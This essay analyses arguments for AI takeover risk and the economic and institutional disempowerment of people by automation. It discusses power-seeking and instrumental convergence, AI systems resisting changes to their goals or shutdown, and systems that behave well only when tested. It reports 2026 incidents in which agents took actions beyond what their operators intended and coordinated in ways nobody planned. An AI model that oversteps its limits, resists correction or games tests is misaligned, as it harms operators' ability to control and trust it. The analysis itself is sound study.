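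Richard Ngo, who had put the argument briefly in 2019, worked it out at length in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Ngo argues that unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals.
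3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

An AI system has a goal, in this sense, if it reliably acts to bring something about, whether or not it feels any desire.

The comparison with gorillas supports the last step of the argument, that greater ability leads to control. When people and gorillas need the same land, people nearly always get it, whether because of individual intelligence or culture. But the comparison doesn't show that a machine would want anything people object to. Humans inherited hunger, fear and rivalry from ancestors who were no cleverer than gorillas, so these drives didn't come from greater intelligence. People cleared the gorillas' forests because they wanted the timber and farmland.

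Ngo accepted much of this, writing that human success also depended on "our relentless drive to survive and thrive". Of the four premises, Ngo was most confident that people would build much more intelligent systems and least confident that these systems would pursue large-scale goals. Ngo also worried that the reasoning about machines' goals might rely too heavily on what people are like, though it is hard to see how else to reason about them.

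Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made the case for alarm in Toronto in November 2026. He said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The second point is a good reason not to assume that a clever machine will be kind or that it will want to rule.

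### Why a machine might seek power

The main argument that machines would seek power, which Bostrom made in 2012, is that some things help with almost any goal. For example, a system told to run a warehouse cannot do so while switched off, and it can do so better with more money, computers and influence over suppliers. Systems with very different goals might therefore all try to stay on and gain resources, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. This argument does not depend on a comparison with animals.

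A capable AI system might try to stop people from changing its goal, which would make its failure unlike most accidents. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that radioactive waste is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it up.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals. But he argues that it does not follow that agents would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument for a machine takeover requires. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

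Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In the best-known result, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues compared how many outcomes each of an agent's choices leaves open. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between two others. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a two in three chance of preferring to stay on. If staying on leads to nine outcomes, the chance rises to nine in ten. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of shuffling an agent's values among the outcomes, the agent prefers the choice that keeps more options open. They conjectured that capable agents would therefore tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

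Thorstad answers this counting argument with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" outcome with Dreamland, a vast network of harmless outcomes. An agent in Dreamland can never leave, but it can count sheep in endless different ways. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose Dreamland, so people could make AI safe by offering it enough ways to count sheep. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, but that reply depends on what the agent values rather than on how many outcomes there are. Thorstad adds that there are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and few ways to help her, but this does not make him likely to harm her.

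This is a convincing objection to the theorem as a forecast, since nobody draws an AI system's values at random. Developers shape them through training, so it matters how well training works, and it has gone wrong in small ways. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that language models understand what people mean far better. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, Russell's example of a machine that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

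The answer is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a system would do after working for hours on a task it could finish only by ignoring a rule.

### The incidents of summer 2026

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's minister for AI, describes incidents from the summer of 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported. In each case, people gave an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. The agents took consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended", and some of these affected systems or people outside the test. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days in ways that nobody had planned.

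All the incidents happened during testing or development. In some, the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards, set a task the agent could not complete as instructed, or told the agent it was in a simulation. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Narayan says that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. That is still a concern for oversight, because the organisations involved know more about these risks than almost anyone and had not taken all the precautions available.

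Three days before Narayan's statement, the chair of the House of Commons science committee sent him a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what rules existed for reporting such incidents and whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

The incidents support the claim that an agent can pursue a goal past the limits its operators meant to set. They also make GPT-4o's answer less reassuring, because a system that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it. But they do not show a drive to rule, since the agents were trying to complete tasks people had given them, and the minister's statement describes none that sought lasting power over anyone.

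Bostrom's argument, however, applies even to an agent with no drive to rule, provided that power would help it reach its goal and it doesn't care enough about what stands in the way. The incidents are small examples of an agent putting its task ahead of its operators' wishes. Nobody yet knows whether this behaviour would grow with the agent's ability and the size of the task, or whether better training and monitoring would remove it first.

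### Where the comparison with animals fails

Gorillas had no part in making humans, whereas people build AI systems, test them and discard the ones they dislike. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", largely for this reason. But choosing how a system is trained does not guarantee control over what it learns. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who had many children, yet humans invented contraception. Testing also removes only the systems that misbehave where testers can see it, so a system that behaves well only during tests would pass.

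In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith discussed the example of evolution with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith did not think the example showed much about how hard the problem is for developers who are trying to solve it, since nothing in evolution monitored humans for drift from its "goal" or adjusted their training to prevent it. That seems right. The example shows that selection can produce unintended goals, but careful developers have tools that evolution lacked.

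Carlsmith limits his argument to systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people. Calculators outdo people at arithmetic but have none of these properties, so the fact that they don't rule us doesn't count against his argument.

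This leaves open whether anyone needs to build such systems. People might get most of the benefits of AI from narrow tools that don't make their own plans. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously in 2021, but it looks less likely today because companies sell agents designed to work through long tasks alone.

Other critics accept that machines may become powerful and different from people, but point out that species often live together without one subjugating the other. People protect honeybees because bees pollinate their crops. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and almost everyone ignores plankton. A powerful machine might likewise trade with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the machine to avoid people as well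 as to conquer them, so ability alone doesn't determine which it would do.

These examples are a good reason not to assume that every difference in goals ends in war. But bees are safe only while people need them, and a machine might find a substitute for whatever people offer that takes fewer resources. Being ignored is not safe either, since people have wiped out many rainforest species they never noticed when they used the land for something else. The species that suffered most were generally those whose land or bodies people could use, so the harmless jellyfish is weak evidence about a machine that wants the same electricity and land as people. Peaceful coexistence can also involve a loss of control, as with a well-fed cat that lives comfortably but has no say in where its owner moves.

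The last objection is that no machine could act unchecked, because rival companies and governments would run many others that could expose or resist it. Carlsmith thinks something like this could work. He can imagine people containing a series of increasingly serious failures and responding with product recalls, tighter laws and international agreements. But safer systems may cost more or do less, which would put cautious users at a disadvantage. Copies of one system might also coordinate better than human groups can, and even systems with different goals might cooperate against people.

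Hundreds of agents coordinated unexpectedly in 2026, which makes this last possibility harder to dismiss, though they were working on tasks and not against humanity. Rivalry among the strong doesn't necessarily protect the weak, either. Humans have always competed with each other, but this has never given gorillas a say. Gorillas have sometimes been protected because some people value them and restrain others. Machines might protect people in the same way, but only if some of the powerful ones valued people.

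### Carlsmith's five per cent

In 2021 Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these estimates to get the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful systems that plan and understand power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
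| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5% |

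By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he had never claimed much precision for it. His low and high values for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The calculation is most useful for showing where people disagree.

Soares disagreed with Carlsmith on almost every point. In his *Comments*, he took a shorter version of the argument from the appendix to Carlsmith's report, gave its three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at 77%. He also objected to multiplying probabilities this way, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each added premise lowers the result. Someone who gave every premise 50% would get 12.5% from three premises but only 1.6% from six. People may also judge later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have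 come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, then precautions have failed repeatedly, which should make further failure seem more likely. Finally, survival may also require several things to go right, and multiplying their probabilities would give a low chance of survival.

Carlsmith had listed the first two dangers himself. His figures for the three-premise version again came to about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He replied to Soares that some outcomes do require several separate things to happen, and that an AI catastrophe requires at least that people build the systems and then fail to control them. Multiplying the probabilities is valid, but the result is unreliable if the guesses are too cautious or misjudge how the premises depend on each other. It also leaves out catastrophes in which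 one of the premises is false, so Carlsmith treats it as a lower bound.

In 2023 a group of forecasters with strong track records gave the conclusion of the same argument a probability of about 1%. They were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build such systems and find them hard to make safe. But they gave only a 5% chance that power-seeking on a damaging scale would go on to disempower humanity, while he gave 40%. They differed from him mainly on how well people could recover from a serious failure. Soares doubted that even warnings would help much, and expected people to keep using risky systems after them.

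### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's estimates are much higher and cover a much shorter time. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he hopes governments will slow it down.

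A week later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. A steady risk of 10% a year would compound to about 27% over three years, so his estimate of even odds implies the danger would rise quickly if nobody slowed down.

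Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He cites the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month, and METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic. He also thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Training on ratings, for instance, rewards a model for scoring well, which is not quite the same as helping people.

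The mathematics and the faster research are strong evidence that machines are becoming more able, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with that ability. A sceptic such as Thorstad can still object on this second point. He wrote before the summer's incidents, but they do not refute his claim that no known failure of training comes close to what a takeover would require. He argues that governments should not base policy on this danger without an argument as strong as their concern. Even if he is right, people could lose influence because institutions no longer needed them, without any machine seeking power.

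Waiting for a strong argument before acting is risky, though, because people could not undo a permanent takeover once they had proof of the danger. Ngo borrows Russell's analogy of a message from space announcing that aliens will land within the next century. It would make sense to prepare even if people doubted that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile. But Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to any danger, however unlikely. If the true chance of catastrophe were far below 1%, researchers would probably have misunderstood something basic, and they would need to correct that misunderstanding before they could make AI any safer.

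## Would people keep their economic weight if machines did the work?

People could lose influence even if no machine sought power, because nobody would need their work. Most adults live mainly on wages. Employers pay those wages because the work would otherwise go undone, so workers have money to spend and can threaten to leave. If machines could do every job, people would lose this economic weight unless their work was still worth paying for or they had another income.

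### An economy made of tasks

Economists who study automation usually describe an economy as a large set of tasks. Joseph Zeira published an early such model in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed the approach since 2018. In these models, people can do all the tasks, machines can do some, and technical progress lets machines do more. A restaurant, for example, has to buy food, cook it, serve it and keep accounts. When software takes over the accounts, the bookkeeper has to look for other work.

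When machines take over some tasks, displaced workers compete for the rest, which lowers wages. But tasks depend on each other, so making some of them cheaper also makes the others more valuable, which raises wages. If bookkeeping costs almost nothing, for example, a restaurant may be able to open a second branch and hire more waiters. Investment in more machines raises wages further, as long as some of the work still requires people.

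Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out what happens as machines approach the point of doing everything. In their model, the economy needs all the tasks in fairly steady proportions, and a unit of machinery does as much of an automated task as a worker does. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine would, while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Here K/L is the amount of machinery per worker and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of machinery per worker and 61% of tasks automated. If the amount of machinery never changed, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. The remaining tasks would then not occupy everyone, so some people would have to do work that machines also do, for no more than a machine costs. With output and wages both starting at 100, their formulas give:

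| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 75% | 127 | 65 | 34% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Output rises by almost a third while wages fall by almost two-thirds. This is the bleakest case, because in practice high profits would lead people to build more machines. Korinek and Suh allowed for this in four simulated scenarios:

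| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
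| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year |

If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people invest. If some tasks always require people, wages can keep rising, as long as automation is slow enough for investment to keep up.

History seems to favour the second possibility. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, observes that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before AI existed. A machine with all the basic abilities could therefore do the new jobs too. This is a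 good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but only once machines have all those abilities.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If land or minerals earn a tenth of all income and nobody can make more of them, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If machines also automate research, they make everything more productive, and wages can grow again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but do not combine them, so the model cannot show which would be larger.

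### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less gloomy about wages. It assumes that machines can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may also keep jobs in crafts, hospitality or entertainment, because the computing power needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere. In either case, nobody pays a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, falls towards zero.

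Yet in Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so their work must be worth at least that much outside the zone.

Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's can both hold because their models assume different starting conditions. In Restrepo's model, people begin with no computing power, so those who move to the zone lose nothing. In Korinek and Suh's, workers start out using a lot of machinery, which its owners could use more profitably elsewhere. After the collapse in their model, the wage equals what a person could produce with no machines. Restrepo's guarantee is therefore much weaker for anyone whose pay depends on equipment that someone else owns. He also accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for a limited resource, though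 he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy.

The labour share could take a long time to approach zero. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If a machine needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's job, the world's computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion people. But a machine may need far less than a brain does, as a calculator does for arithmetic, so these figures are not a sound basis for predicting when the labour share would approach zero.

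Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working. After AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed." People in his model could be richer than they are now, but threatening to stop working would give them almost no bargaining power.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine-hour

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. By the same reasoning, even if machines were better than people at every task, it would be most productive to use them for some tasks and leave others to people.

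The principle is sound, but it concerns who should do which task. As a comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out, it does not determine what anyone earns. For work that a machine can do equally well, the limit is:

highest hourly wage = price of a machine-hour ÷ hours of human work it replaces

If a machine costs $2 an hour and packs boxes four times as fast as a person, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to pack boxes. People could still find work at that rate, as comparative advantage implies, but they would earn $4 for an eight-hour day. If a better machine at the same price were eight times as fast as a person, the limit would fall to 25 cents an hour.

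The result changes if machine time is scarce. If drug companies would pay $200 an hour to use a machine, the warehouse would have to match that price. A person could then earn up to $50 an hour packing boxes, despite being no better at it than before. Smith is optimistic because he expects computing power to remain limited and to have more valuable uses than replacing every worker.

But a price of $200 would give companies a strong reason to build more machines, which would push the price back down towards the cost of making and running them. Wages would stay high only if demand for machine time kept growing faster than supply. The machines' owners might also bid against people for land and electricity, raising the cost of living while wages stood still.

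Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, guessed in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years, and two in three within a century. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, state support or charity. Markets do not guarantee a decent living even without competition from AGI, since about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today.

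The limit on wages does not apply when customers want a person to do the work. Football fans pay to watch people play, and a robot that never missed a penalty would not replace the players. Korinek and Suh call jobs that societies reserve for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything. A government could also protect other jobs by slowing automation, but in their simulation this eventually sacrifices almost all the output that full automation would have produced.

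Korinek and Suh doubt that every nostalgic job would last. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to justify keeping human ones. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because a machine provided it. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but much less so for sport or friendship, where people want a human being. Paying for human work is a harder problem, because people with no other income could entertain and look after one another but would still have to buy food and energy from whoever owned the machines.

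### What happened to the horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could pull ploughs as well as ever, but tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply. Once a horse's work was worth less than its feed, farmers stopped breeding replacements. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, but that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

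The horses that machines replaced are a good counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage always keeps workers in demand, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to people, because horses owned nothing and could not vote. They could not save, buy shares, demand a pension or retrain for other work, and their owners decided whether they bred. People who lost their wages would still have any property they had acquired and whatever their governments gave them, so their economic weight would depend more on ownership and politics than on the labour market.

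### American pay and jobs in 2026

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a measure that leaves out government and farms and counts some of the income of self-employed people.

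Most of this decline cannot be due to current AI. Labour's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) studied automation as a possible cause of a fall over the previous forty years, but they meant earlier machines and software. Economists also blame competition from cheaper workers abroad, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies.

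AI may still have contributed to the latest part of the fall. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the second-quarter figure to a productivity boom in which output has grown faster than wages. The task models predict this as automation spreads, but other causes of higher productivity would have the same effect. Workers' pay can also rise while their share falls, if profits rise faster.

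Evidence on jobs is more specific to AI. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work, compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they found 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million (about 4%) fewer than the trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it barely changed across the economy as a whole.

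The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, when few companies were making serious use of AI. The drop in entry-level openings is better evidence that AI plays some part, because it is concentrated in the industries that use AI most, though those industries may also have hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

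Some careful studies have found almost no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants and software developers, with official records of their pay. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average changes of more than a per cent or two. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that AI had not noticeably disrupted the American labour market overall. The Danish study is the stronger evidence because it follows individual workers, but its data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could do long tasks alone. It would also miss many young people who were never hired.

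Forecasts for the next decade cannot replace such measurements. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the American economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. So far, AI may have made it harder to start an office career, but most people still earn their living from work that employers need.

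### Owning the machines

If wages collapsed, people might keep their economic weight by owning the machines. Humanity would then resemble a landed aristocracy, living well on what AI systems produced. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, uses the same comparison to argue that this arrangement would not last. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was most of the capital. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

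Millidge thinks the aristocrats lost out because factories and railways became more valuable than farmland, and newcomers built them. Owners today might do no better at moving their money into whatever AI makes valuable. They could buy a little of everything, but the fastest growth often happens in new companies that ordinary investors cannot buy into. Even a small loss to newcomers adds up. If newcomers take 1% of the original owners' remaining share in each round of growth, the owners have half their original share after 69 rounds. If newcomers take half each time, the owners have about 3% left after five rounds.

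This arithmetic holds only if the newcomers can keep what they gain. The industrialists had property rights, whereas a company owns its AI systems and everything they earn. Unless AI systems can own property in law or in practice, their gains go to some human owner, and wealth moves between people rather than away from humanity. Millidge recognises this and proposes preventing AI systems that can copy and support themselves independently. He sees little direct commercial reason to build them, but thinks mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy could produce them anyway.

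Millidge's last argument is that people would lose control even if machines owned nothing. Shareholders already have little control over companies, because managers know far more about the business and have more reason to pay attention to it. AI managers would be faster and even better informed. The owners might still receive dividends but be unable to judge what the company was doing, like the farm owner who could no longer tell why a harvest had failed. Millidge accepts that nearly everyone might live far better than today, and that people's political power might outlast their economic power.

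Most people also own too little capital for it to replace their wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is property, usually a home, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy.

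In the past, capital accumulation partly corrected this inequality. Each worker can use only so much equipment, so as the rich bought more of it, its returns fell and the workers who used it became more valuable. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this correction, because robots could use the extra equipment. The rich could then save and reinvest without driving down their own returns, and inequality would keep growing.

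Broad ownership would help people keep their economic weight. Trammell and Patel propose heavy taxes on large fortunes and inheritances, possibly with a grant to every newborn. They also propose ways for small savers to pool their money and earn the same returns as the rich. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its proceeds. Redistribution could also become easier in one respect, since high taxes would no longer discourage people from working.

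The main obstacle to taxing capital is that it can move. If two countries start with equal amounts and one raises its taxes, investors can put all their new money into the other. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade, but with returns of 100% it takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need international agreement. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates their prediction that labour's share will fall to zero from their claim that only a global tax could then prevent extreme inequality. The distinction is sensible because a country could also spread ownership through a public investment fund, as Norway has done with its oil money.

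Even this might preserve people's incomes better than their influence. The best case in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, quoted in Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, would rather use the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services than rely on cash payments, because "tighter job markets give workers options," as Irwin and Brown quote him.

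Almost everyone grows up able to work, but many people inherit no capital. In a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working. Broad ownership would therefore last only if governments renewed it for each generation, including for people whose work they no longer needed.

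## Would institutions still serve people they no longer needed?

In an automated economy, most people's incomes would depend on governments sharing out what machines produced. Governments today have practical reasons to look after their people, who pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If machines took over these roles, people would have to rely on elections, laws and goodwill.

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, has tried to identify the minimum someone must believe to think AI deserves attention. Every powerful system built so far relies on people. A court cannot serve a summons if no clerk, lawyer or judge turns up. A search engine answers queries without human help, but it would soon fail without people to maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover on Mars can do a few things unaided, but it affects the Earth only through the people who use its data.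 AI may make it possible to build systems that are as powerful as a government or a bank but run without people. Flint thinks this possibility justifies paying attention to AI, whether or not it has goals of its own.

Flint doesn't claim that working inside a system gives a person a say in it, since a clerk may have no power to change the court. The argument for concern is that systems without people in them could become more powerful at every level within years or decades, because engineers can improve machines by trial and error, which they have never been able to do with human minds. At first, this would give the systems' owners more power. Flint considers that dangerous in itself, because humanity's growing power has also made it more capable of destroying itself. One objection is that hardly any technology before nuclear weapons posed such a danger, so history provides very few examples.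 The objection weakens Flint's case for alarm, but not the observation that institutions have always needed people to run them.

### How institutions could stop serving people

Much of the recent debate about that observation concerns *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which asks why economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want, even though nothing guarantees it. People achieve some of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest happens because institutions cannot work without people. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. Cultures have similarly always needed human audiences to pass them on.

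Governments depend on people in several ways, and each gives people some protection:

| What governments need | How the need protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | Governments gain when people are healthy, educated and employed | Most revenue could come from AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, or stand aside while a government falls | Machines could watch, police and fight |
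| Officials and judges | They can use their own judgement when they apply a rule | AI systems could write and apply laws too complex for people to follow |

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but the elite unit they sent to storm the Russian parliament refused. Such refusals are an unreliable protection. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government removed him and had to find other officers who would. A government with automated weapons would not need to find willing officers.

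Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push institutions to replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival. A government that keeps people in its army and offices may fear falling behind its neighbours. Dafoe made a similar argument about earlier technologies.

A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy food and housing, but they depend on the government's payments, while the government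 no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people are rich and safe and still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones, so elections change little. In the extreme one, people cannot afford land or energy because machines use both more profitably, or the state treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

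There is good evidence that institutions now depend on people. Consumer spending, for instance, makes up about 70% of the American economy. There is much weaker evidence that this dependence is the main reason institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues say that it accounts for most of the match between what states do and what people want, but they don't measure it against elections, courts or shared beliefs. They point out that nobody has seen a society without this dependence, which makes the claim hard to test. They suggest tracking, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex laws become. They also leave open at what point a loss of influence becomes critical. Their conclusion that the loss could be global, permanent and even fatal is therefore conjecture, though each step towards it is plausible.

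The powerful can need people and still treat them badly, as they did under slavery. Kulveit and colleagues cite political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that states built schools because they depended on their citizens. Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

### The intelligence curse

Rentier states are the nearest thing to a test, because their governments live on resource income and depend little on taxing their people's work. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine attribute much of this pattern to incentives, since a government that sells oil doesn't need educated taxpayers and so gains little from better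 schools. They predict an "intelligence curse" in which governments and companies that earn their income from AI likewise lose their reason to invest in people.

Drago and Laine argue that parents' lasting demand for human teachers, a common reply to this concern, is no help if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

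Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how taxes on work could dwindle:

largest possible labour tax revenue, as a share of GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks when taxes rise. For illustration, if ε is 1 and owners of capital receive 40% of income, a government can raise at most 37.5% of GDP by taxing work. That limit falls to about 17% if they receive 80% of income, and to about 5% if they receive 95%.

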